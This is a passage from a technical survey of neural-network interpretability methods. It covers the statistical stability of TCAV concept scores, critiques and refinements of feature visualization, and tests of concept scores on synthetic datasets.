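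The constants also depend on implementation details. On the census network, stronger regularization made the CAV more stable, and the choice of layer and the scaling of activations also mattered. The classifier's random starting point made almost no difference. An analyst who changes the network or the layer therefore needs to re-estimate how many examples are enough.

### Why the score can keep jumping

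The four zebra gradients from the first section show how a small change in the CAV can cause a large change in the score. A new draw of random examples might tilt the CAV about 11.5 degrees in either direction, from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.20) or (0.98, -0.20).

| Gradient of the image | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Along (0.98, 0.20) | Along (0.98, −0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.2) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
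| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| (−0.05, 0.3) | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| TCAV score | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The tilt to (0.98, 0.20) turns one slightly negative sensitivity slightly positive, which raises the score from 0.75 to 1. The opposite tilt lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. The average sensitivity changes much less, from 0.24 to 0.28 with the first tilt and to 0.18 with the second.

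Larger samples make such tilts smaller, which makes the sign of the sensitivity more consistent for some images but not all. If the second component of the CAV varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sensitivity of the third image is positive in about 20 per cent of runs. With four times as many random examples, the share drops to about 5 per cent, and with sixteen times as many it is below 0.1 per cent. But for an image with the gradient (0, 0.3), the sign depends only on which way the CAV tilts, so the sensitivity is positive in about half of runs at any sample size.

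Wenkmann and Garreau call such images borderline points. If a class contains a fixed share of them, the variance of its TCAV score stops falling at some level above zero. Testing more zebra photographs doesn't solve the problem, because they all share one CAV and images with similar gradients flip together. Only images whose sensitivity is zero in the limit keep flipping however large N gets. Those with sensitivity merely close to zero flip over a limited range of N, and an experiment that ends at N = 300 can't distinguish the two.

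The variance stops falling at very different levels in different settings. The following standard deviations of the TCAV score between runs come from Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves.

| Network and data | How the CAV is computed | N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| | Support vector machine | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | Difference of means | 0.07 | 0.02 |
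| BERT, film reviews | Logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| | Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| | Difference of means | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Small network, census records (concept "female") | Support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| | Difference of means (both concepts) | 0.43 | 0.08 |

For the photographs, a reader would rarely mistake a score of 0.75 for 0.5, even with the worst of these values. That mistake would be common for the census records with a support vector machine, even with 300 random examples.

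Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling off largely to borderline points. Judging by their fitted curves, some of the variation probably also comes from classifiers that still differ between runs at N = 300. The score stays unstable mainly where the CAV's own variation levels off above zero, as with the support vector machine. For BERT with the difference of means, the score's variation doesn't level off at all.

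### Averaging over several runs

Kim and colleagues' software outputs the average score over repeated runs. If s runs are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/s. With the 30 runs that Nicolson and colleagues use, a standard deviation of 0.15 for a single run would fall to about 0.03 for the average. When Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 random images into more and more separate batches, with one CAV per batch, the variance of the average score fell as this formula predicts.

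With a fixed total of R random examples, however, each run receives only R/s of them, and smaller batches give noisier scores. If the variance of a single run is a/N + b, the average over s runs has variance

a/R + b/s.

Splitting the sample into more runs therefore reduces only b, the part that more examples per run would not remove. For ResNet-50 with logistic regression and R = 2,000, the standard deviation is about 0.012 with ten runs of 200 examples and about 0.007 with fifty runs of 40. For BERT with the difference of means, b is practically zero, so splitting does not reduce the standard deviation.

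Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means and as many random examples per run as possible when someone needs a stable CAV, for example to steer a model by adding the vector to its activations. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging over many runs of modest size. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs on the same total sample multiplied the computing time by about 1.5.

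Runs normally all use the same concept examples, so averaging over runs can't remove the error that comes from the choice of those examples. Suppose there are M concept examples and N random images, and activations have the same variance V within each set. A CAV computed from the difference of means then has a total variance of V/M + V/N. At M = 30 and N = 300, using unlimited random images would reduce this by only 9 per cent. Almost all the variance comes from which 30 concept examples, such as pictures of stripes, the analyst happened to collect, and the spread between ordinary reruns doesn't reveal it. Wenkmann and Garreau's additional experiments confirm that more concept examples generally make the CAV more stable.

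### A smooth count

According to Schnoor and colleagues, the fault lies in the TCAV score's yes-or-no count of positive sensitivities. Their α-TCAV replaces it with a smooth function and averages over the images of the class:

score = average of Φ(αS(x)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with Φ(−1) = 0.16, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α makes the score almost equal to the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near zero makes it close to 0.5 for every concept.

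With α = 10 and the CAV (1, 0), the four zebra images contribute 1.00, 0.84, 0.31 and 1.00, which average to a score of about 0.79. After the tilt to (0.98, 0.20), they contribute 1.00, 1.00, 0.54 and 1.00, and the score is about 0.89. The smooth score rises by 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary score. An image with zero sensitivity contributes 0.5 to the smooth score, so a concept with no influence no longer looks like one that counts against the class.

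To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one image, computed from N examples, as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The sign of μ determines whether the concept favours the class for this image. They derive two values:

- α† = √N/σ, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the sensitivity between draws. If nothing is known about μ beforehand, Φ(α†S) is the probability that μ is positive, given the observed S. In the zebra example, α = 10 would be this value if the sensitivities had a standard deviation of 0.1.
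- α\* = α†/√(s − 1), which reproduces the average score of s separate runs on the same total sample. Its variance is never larger than that of the average, and for a neutral image, with μ = 0, it is about a third smaller.

Both formulas require σ, which the proofs treat as known but an analyst has to estimate. The value of σ also differs between images. For example, if only the second component of the CAV varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.18 for the zebra image with gradient (0.1, 0.9) and 0 for the image with gradient (0.4, 0). Schnoor and colleagues estimate a single σ for each concept and layer from the spread of the sensitivities across the images of the class, so the resulting α can be too steep for some images and too flat for others.

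Smoothing doesn't always remove the plateau in variance. With a fixed α, the variance for a neutral image falls roughly as 1/N. But α† grows with N, so the smoothing function gets steeper as the noise shrinks, and the variance stays at 1/12 whatever the sample size, a third of the 1/4 for the yes-or-no count. This is reasonable for a probability, since more data can't establish a positive or negative effect where there is none.

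Schnoor and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-50 with three textures, 1,000 random images and 50 repetitions, using the similar logistic curve in place of Φ. They first rescaled the sensitivities to a typical size of 1. With α = 1, the smooth scores had only 8 to 13 per cent of the variance of the averaged yes-or-no scores, but they moved towards 0.5. Low variance alone does not make a score useful, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have zero variance. With α = 3, the scores stayed close to the averaged ones and the gain in stability was moderate. The time saving is clearer, because one smooth score took about 2 seconds and an average over 50 CAVs took about 11.

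Another of their comparisons can't separate the benefit of smoothing from the benefit of more data. The variance of the smooth scores fell as the total sample grew, while that of the ordinary score stayed roughly constant. But the smooth scores were calculated from the whole sample, and the ordinary score was always calculated from batches of 50.

### One large sample or many small ones

Schnoor and colleagues recommend using the whole sample for one CAV, rather than splitting it, and applying the smooth function. This contradicts Wenkmann and Garreau's advice for scores. The two teams agree that the variance of a CAV falls as 1/N, and that averaging a score over s runs of a given size divides its variance by s. Schnoor and colleagues add that splitting also changes the average score. In their model, a yes-or-no count from one CAV built on all N examples has the mean Φ(√N μ/σ), while the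 average over batches of n = N/s examples has the mean Φ(√n μ/σ), which is closer to 0.5.

The following table shows the results of applying their model to a single image, with 400 examples used either for one CAV or for ten CAVs from 40 examples each. Each entry is the mean score ± its standard deviation.

| Effect of the concept | Yes-or-no count, one CAV | Yes-or-no count, ten CAVs | Smooth with α\*, one CAV | Smooth with α†, one CAV |
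|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (μ = 0) | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |
| Weak (μ = 0.1σ) | 0.98 ± 0.15 | 0.74 ± 0.14 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| Clear (μ = 0.2σ) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |

For a neutral image, splitting into ten CAVs gives a much more stable yes-or-no score than using one. When the effect is weak, the stability is about equal, but splitting lowers the mean from 0.98 to 0.74. When the effect is clear, splitting makes the score both less stable and less decisive. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice is therefore good for classes with many borderline images, as long as the analyst keeps the yes-or-no count. The smooth score with α\* has the same means as the ten-run average and a smaller spread in every row, so splitting has no advantage over it within this model.

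The two papers' different assumptions explain little of this. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept examples as fixed, whereas Schnoor and colleagues treat them as randomly drawn, but setting the variance of the concept examples to zero in Schnoor and colleagues' formulas still gives the same 1/N law. The shift towards 0.5 also remains, because it comes from the smaller batches. The shift may be weaker in practice than in the model, because the model also divides the concept examples among the batches, while an ordinary rerun keeps all of them.

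The disagreement is mainly about the goal. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the standard score and try to make it as repeatable as possible, whereas Schnoor and colleagues change the score so that it also reflects how strong the evidence is. Schnoor and colleagues' case against splitting is convincing where the normal model holds and σ is well estimated. An analyst who keeps the standard score should at least report the batch size, since averages from batches of 40 and of 200 can differ even for the same network and concept.

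### Repeatable scores for the wrong concept

Kim and colleagues reasoned that a meaningful concept should produce consistent scores across runs, but scores can also be consistent when the concept isn't meaningful. If every photograph in the striped set also shows grass, the CAV will represent nearly the same mixture of stripes and grass with each new draw of random images, and a larger N will only bring it closer to that mixture.

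A significance test over many runs doesn't catch this, and can make matters worse. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.07, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.003, so a mean of 0.51 differs significantly from 0.5. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried the test on GoogLeNet with pairs that should be unrelated: colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". Every concept came out significant. They had chosen the pairs by intuition, so the network may really have used some of the concepts, but a test that accepts all of them gives little protection against false positives. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the images, trains vectors on the shuffled labels and counts how often these score at least as extremely as the real CAV. They combined this with their own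 sensitivity measure, which moves the activations a whole step along the CAV instead of using the gradient. The false positive rate was then 5 per cent for colour and 13 per cent for texture, and zero for both after correction for multiple tests.

Smooth scores depend on the size of each sensitivity, which can also be misleading. Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of all the cancerous samples in a set of tissue images and trained a network on the set. They then slightly changed the contrast of individual images and recorded how the network's prediction changed. The gradient-based sensitivities to contrast had no detectable correlation with the changes in prediction (rank correlation −0.09, p = 0.42).

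## Tests of feature visualization on trained networks

The theorems on feature visualization do not establish whether an ordinary trained network processes a synthetic image the same way as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Through roughly the first two thirds of its layers, the network processed photographs of a class and the visualization of that class about as differently as it processed photographs of different classes.

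### Comparing activations layer by layer

If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with units in the last layer because each gives the score for one class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to.

They picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and used Olah and colleagues' method to make 10 visualizations of each. They then ran the visualizations and a set of ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out photographs it misclassified. For pairs of images, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the two images' activations in each layer. The correlation is 1 if the activations have the same order from weakest to strongest for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

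Even photographs of the same class don't reach a correlation of 1, so Geirhos and colleagues put the results on a scale with two reference points:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, if r_same is 0.40, r_diff is 0.30 and r_vis is 0.31, the similarity is 0.1.

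The similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Some rise towards the end was to be expected, since the optimization directly targets a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in the late layers don't prove that the network produced them in the same way.

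A visualization may leave out ordinary low-level detail and still be a good explanation, much as a line drawing of a cat has neither fur nor background. Geirhos and colleagues accept this objection for the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but reply that a useful image should at least produce activations similar to those for photographs in the later layers, where Olah and colleagues found units for parts of objects and more complex things. The reply is convincing in principle, but their measure of similarity may exaggerate the mismatch because it correlates activations position by position. A photograph usually shows one animal near the middle, whereas a visualization often repeats the same parts all over the image, so a channel that detects paws could respond strongly to both and still produce different maps. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would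 show how much this matters.

The scale also magnifies small differences in correlation. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers where r_same and r_diff differed by less than 0.01, but in a layer just above that limit, a change of 0.01 moves the similarity from 0 to 1. Values near 0 are therefore weaker evidence in layers where photographs of the same class have little in common.

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check only because they are unlike the images the network was trained on. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the reference points with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still activated the network more similarly to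 each other than visualizations did to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result. Visualizations may be much further from the training data than NINCO is, but that would be a weak defence, because the user wants to know how the network handles photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can edit a network can change its feature visualizations while barely changing its accuracy.

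### Why passing would not be enough

A visualization that passes the check may still be wrong, although failing is evidence against it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. The visualization of a unit that responds only to the grass might show realistic cows on grass. This image would activate the network much as the photographs do, so it would pass the check, and the user would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Natural exemplars pass automatically because they are photographs.

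The evidence is also limited to one network from 2014, units whose meaning was already known, and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues expect that other networks might give different results, and they propose the check as a routine test for new methods. However, a method that copies the activations of real photographs would pass this test easily.

### Units that respond to several things

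Unlike most class units, many units in the middle of a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

Activation maximization can hide that a unit responds to more than one concept. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for the best possible cat face and 9 for the best possible car front. A search that finds the true maximum returns only the cat face. If the unit instead adds up the evidence for both, the best image may be a collage of cat and car parts that matches no real input. Restarting the search from other images may also turn up the car, but it isn't guaranteed to find every concept the unit responds to.

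A much-cited neuron in Inception-V1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that it really detects pointed, V-shaped contours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

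If Cammarata is right, the neuron has a single meaning, but a picture of a cat or a car would not reveal it. To see the contour, someone has to compare many inputs, including similar ones that don't activate the neuron, and a maximized image can't provide those. The practical difficulty is therefore the same whether the neuron has two meanings or one that is hard to recognize.

Cammarata believes that neurons with one main meaning are common. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, but he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, is close to 90 per cent, counting the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range separately. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable.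 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. These percentages come from language models, so they don't show how many units in image networks have several meanings.

### Making the images more like photographs

Most newer methods try to give synthetic images the statistics of natural ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, first investigated why Olah and colleagues' method works poorly on recent networks. They visualized all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches, and averaged the strength of each frequency. The visualizations had far more energy in the high frequencies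 than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

Their remedy was MACO, the method that fixes the strength of every frequency. An image is

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r the list of strengths and φ the list of phases. MACO sets r to the average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only φ, because people recognize objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of values to optimize. It also made do with two random transformations, where Olah and colleagues had used about a dozen.

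Fel and colleagues compared MACO with older methods on three scores, all of which apply only to class units. One of them, plausibility, measures how closely a visualization resembles real images of its class. They left out methods that rely on a learned image model, since those would inevitably score better. The exclusion was fair, but it shows a weakness of such scores, which are higher for natural-looking images regardless of where their content comes from.

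*VITAL*, from 2025, matches a synthetic image's activations to those of reference photographs instead of maximizing an activation. The photographs are either random images of a class or the patches that most activate a unit. In a few chosen layers, the method sorts each channel's activations from lowest to highest, both for the photographs and for the synthetic image. It then adjusts the synthetic image to reduce the squared differences between the two sorted lists.

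Sorting discourages repeated patterns. Suppose a channel has four positions and its activations are 0, 0, 1 and 6 for a photograph with one eye. A visualization covered in eyes might give 6, 5, 6 and 6. The sorted lists are (0, 0, 1, 6) and (5, 6, 6, 6), with a mean squared difference of 21.5. An image with a single eye in a different place could give 6, 0, 1 and 0, which sorts to the same list as the photograph, so the difference is zero.

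*VITAL* compares its method with MACO, Olah and colleagues' method, and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics but doesn't work on vision transformers. The following table shows how often the network under study and CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, recognized the class that a visualization was meant to show.

| Network under study | Source of the images | Recognized by that network | Recognized by CLIP |
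|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Olah and colleagues' method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| | *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| | Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16, a vision transformer | Olah and colleagues' method | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| | *VITAL* | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| | Real photographs | – | 64.8% |

The low figures for the older methods mean that ResNet-50 usually assigned an image optimized for one of its classes to a different class. This can happen because the optimization raises the target class's logit but does not prevent other logits from rising further. The result supports Geirhos and colleagues' finding with a different network and test.

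The high scores for *VITAL* are less informative than they look. An image whose activations match those of real cats will be classified as a cat, and the same matching would help it pass the layer-by-layer check. The CLIP score is more independent, because the method doesn't use CLIP. But a program that returned a photograph from the reference set would do well on all these measures while revealing nothing about the unit beyond what natural exemplars already show.

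Copying the reference set also gives up some of the advantage that optimization has over natural exemplars. If every reference photograph shows a cow on grass, the matched image will tend to include grass. *VITAL* addresses this, mainly for units in the middle of the network, by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit. In one example, involving a unit that detects animal ears, an earlier layer also had strong background activations, and the weighting removed most of the background from the image. The weighting relies on an attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, so errors in the attribution can cause errors in the image. People in a small study rated these images as clearer than the alternatives, but their ratings don't show whether the images were more accurate.

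### Sampling from a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues argue that a single best image can be unrepresentative even with a good penalty on unnatural images. If every pixel varies independently around medium grey, for example, the most probable image is plain grey, though almost no sample looks like that. They therefore draw samples from a distribution. Their program uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates how a change would affect the activation under study, and adjusts the image slightly to increase that activation.

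One study compared its feature visualization method with MACO on the image network DINOv3, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. For 100 randomly chosen features, it brought each method to a similar activation, so that none could score well with attractive images that barely activated the feature. An automatic measure of image quality gave the study's method 0.58 and MACO 0.42, and a second measure gave 6.8 and 4.5. In a blinded comparison, four people rated the clarity of the shared concept at an average of 2.9 out of 4 for the study's method and 1.9 for MACO. Two AI models also rated the study's method higher.

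These scores measure quality and clarity, and the features have no known labels to check a description against. Raters could agree on a clear concept that came from the diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images may bias explanations towards natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the activation of one feature between 16 and 18 while adding a second objective that rewarded images for matching a text prompt. As the score for matching the prompt rose from about 4 to 41, the content of the images changed greatly. They treat this as a warning against guiding explanations with text. The result also shows that very different images can activate a feature about equally strongly. When that happens, the image model largely determines what the user sees, rather than the feature.

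### Visualizing features inside an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied feature visualization to a diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared visualizations of single channels with visualizations of sparse autoencoder features from the same layer. If the autoencoder separates the meanings that a channel mixes, its features should give clearer images.

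The usual procedure has to be changed for a diffusion model. The same feature can respond to different things early and late in denoising. For each feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore found up to three steps at which it was most often among the 20 strongest features, and made separate images for each step. They optimized the compressed representation the model works on, because optimizing pixels took about ten times as long. They started from an image that the model generated with the feature artificially amplified.

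The visualizations of the channels were confusing. One showed a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the channel's natural exemplars were dogs, cats and bears. Another showed butterfly shapes at one step and noise at the others. Several autoencoder features gave much clearer images of human figures, roses or cables, which matched their exemplars.

Optimizing images for the most interesting feature produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, whatever the starting image or step. The starting images did not show this diagonal, so the optimization must have introduced it. The feature's exemplars shared no object or texture, but all had a diagonal composition, which is hard to notice without the synthetic images.

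The starting images are a reason for caution, because without them every channel and feature in the test ended in noise. For the human-figure feature, the images at one of the three steps were plain and resembled the starting image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also chose the settings by eye, separately for channels and features, and kept the better of two versions for each unit. One feature looked like a muddy crowd until they strengthened the random transformations, and then it looked like cables. The exemplars support the cables, but without them an analyst would have had two different answers for the same feature. The researchers selected the clear examples from one layer of one model, so these show that autoencoder features can give better images but not how often they do.

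### Synthetic images and the brain

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from neuroscience, because researchers can test the images on real neurons as well as on the network that produced them. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) builds on two such experiments from 2019. Walker and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to model neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Both teams synthesized images that should strongly excite particular neurons and showed them to the animals. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to ordinary ones.

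The experiments show that activation maximization can find real preferences, because the animals' neurons would not be expected to respond to synthetic patterns that merely exploited quirks of the networks. In an artificial network, a program can compute how strongly the synthetic image activates a unit, so the dispute is about how the unit responds to other images.

Bladon and Bent used TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts brain activity, as measured by functional MRI, at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. They optimized still images for seven regions whose preferred stimuli neuroscientists already know, and used no animals or new recordings. For each region, they maximized the average predicted activation there minus the average elsewhere, because images optimized for the region alone tended to activate many regions. They made five images per region from different random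 starts, with the same settings throughout.

The results mostly agreed with textbook descriptions. From V1 to V4, successive stages of visual processing, the images changed from dense, small edges to larger curves. The images for the fusiform face area, which responds most to faces, contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for the middle temporal area, which responds to motion, were still images but had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The parahippocampal place area responds most to scenes and buildings, but its images contained only parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them further.

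For five of the seven regions, the best image activated its target region more than it activated any of the other six. The image for V2 activated V1 slightly more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and the image for V3 activated V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179). This overlap is not surprising, because these neighbouring regions have similar preferences.

Bladon and Bent used no learned image model, so the faces can't have come from a generator trained on faces. This makes their result stronger than many earlier ones. But they judged by eye whether the images matched each region, already knowing what the region should prefer. Asking people to pair unlabelled images with regions would have been a stricter test. The results also describe TRIBE v2's predictions, and no one has tested whether the brain would respond to these images in the same way.

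Bladon and Bent's images for the face area also show that a higher activation need not mean a clearer picture. The best synthetic image had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for the one photograph of a face they tried. A colour version reached 0.343, but a fine, unnatural texture partly covered the face. Among the greyscale images, the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing a representative image by inspection instead of by activation. This works for a region known to prefer faces. For a unit whose role is unknown, the analyst has no known preference to guide the choice, and picking the most recognizable image may favour whatever they expected to find.

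## Concept scores on images built from known rules

Concept scores for an ordinary classifier are hard to check because nobody knows which concepts the classifier uses. With synthetic data, the experimenter writes the rules that produce the images and knows, for example, that a picture belongs to the class "striped triangles" only if it contains a striped triangle. If some other concept gets a high score, either the score is wrong or the network has learned something other than the intended rule, and it can be difficult to tell which. *CENDRe* (2026), which compares concept-finding methods on synthetic signals, points out that there is no direct ground truth about what a network relies on, so such tests have to assume that a trained network uses the features planted in the data. Several of the results below depend on that assumption.

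### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, they replaced a share of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each on a different version. A network could learn to classify from the picture, the caption or both.

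They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could evidently classify from the picture, and if accuracy fell, the network had depended on the caption. For the TCAV scores, they computed two CAVs for each class, one from its photographs and one from its captions with all other pixels shuffled.

The scores followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, all four networks did well, and the picture had a high score in each. For cucumbers, a larger share of random captions in training raised both the accuracy and the picture's score. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of the networks. The participants correctly identified which of the two concepts mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

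This is better evidence than a plausible-looking score for zebras, because removing the captions shows what the network does without them. But it only shows whether the picture alone is sufficient. A network that used both could do well without captions and still give them a lot of weight when they were present. The comparison is also loose, since accuracy and the share of positive sensitivities are different quantities that can only be expected to rise and fall together. Finally, many concepts people want to test overlap or usually occur together, which makes them harder to separate than a caption and a picture.

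### The Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements to study harder cases. Each image is 256 by 256 pixels and contains four objects, which vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). Each of the 69 classes is a combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "blue triangles" or "spotted red squares". An image belongs to every class whose combination appears in it.

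Having several objects per image makes the task harder, because the network has to link the texture and shape of the same object. For example, an image with a solid triangle and a striped circle contains stripes and a triangle but no striped triangle. A small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on new images from the standard version, which has more colours and shapes. Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network can only be this accurate if it uses the concepts correctly. This is convincing as long as all combinations of colour, shape and texture occur in the data, because then the network can't use one concept as a proxy for another.

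The probe sets are also built from rules. For "red", the concept examples contain four red objects with random shapes and textures, and the negative examples are ordinary images from the dataset.

### Vectors in different layers

An analyst who computes a CAV has to choose a layer, and would like the choice not to matter. Nicolson and colleagues define what this would require. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, so that activations a in the earlier layer lead to activations f(a) in the later one. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later layer are consistent if

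f(a + u) = f(a) + v for every a.

Adding u in the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect on the output as adding v in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f has the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,

where M is a matrix, b is a constant and g is periodic in the direction of u, meaning that g(a + u) = g(a). Their proof takes derivatives. If f(a + u) − f(a) is the same for every a, the derivative of f must repeat with each step of u, and the integral of a repeating derivative is a repeating function plus a linear one. The result also holds without derivatives, which is useful because ReLU has none at zero. For any matrix M with Mu = v, the function f(a) − Ma returns to the same value after each step of u, so it can serve as g.

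A linear f meets the condition, with v = Mu, but a ReLU generally doesn't. For a single neuron with u = 1, adding u raises the output by 1 if the value before the ReLU is 2, by 0.6 if it is −0.4, and not at all if it is −3. No single v matches all three. A network could in principle compute a function that repeats in exactly the direction of a CAV, but Nicolson and colleagues consider this unlikely. For stripes in ResNet-50, they measured the distance between the two sides of the definition. Ordinary CAVs came closer to consistency than random vectors, but even a v optimized to minimize the distance left some error.

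The definition is stricter than a TCAV user needs, because two inconsistent vectors can still agree on the sign of every sensitivity, and therefore on the TCAV score. To find out how often the scores themselves conflict, Nicolson and colleagues took the significant TCAV scores for each pair of class and concept and calculated the share p of layers in which the score was above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is

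|2p − 1|,

which is 1 if all layers are on the same side of the random average and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

| | Elements, small network | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs scoring 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

These means imply that, on average, 92 to 93 per cent of the layers were on the majority side. If a coin toss decided the side of each of eight layers, the mean would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more often than by chance. Still, in nearly a quarter of the pairs on Elements and a seventh of those on ImageNet, at least one layer in four was on the minority side.

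In one case on Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" in the fourth layer and to count against it in the fifth. The fifth-layer result is more plausible, because under the dataset's rules turning a square into a cross can never create a solid red square. An analyst studying a classifier of photographs would have no such rule to check against. The accuracy of the linear classifiers wouldn't help the analyst choose between the layers either, because it was above 93 per cent in both. In ResNet-50, stripes favoured "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested but seemed irrelevant to them in earlier layers.

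Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs in different layers represent different parts of a concept. When they applied activation maximization to CAVs for "car", earlier layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognizable sections of cars. A "cross" vector in an earlier layer might similarly represent mostly straight edges and corners, which squares also have. In that case, the positive score would be correct for edges but mislabeled as a score for crosses.

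### Attempts to make the layers agree

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the default support vector machine and recommends a method that amounts to the difference of means. The paper compares each layer's TCAV scores with those of the penultimate layer, which comes just before the class scores. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over concepts. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on SCDB, a synthetic dataset of large geometric shapes that contain smaller ones.

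| Steps back from the penultimate layer | SCDB, difference of means | SCDB, support vector machine | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

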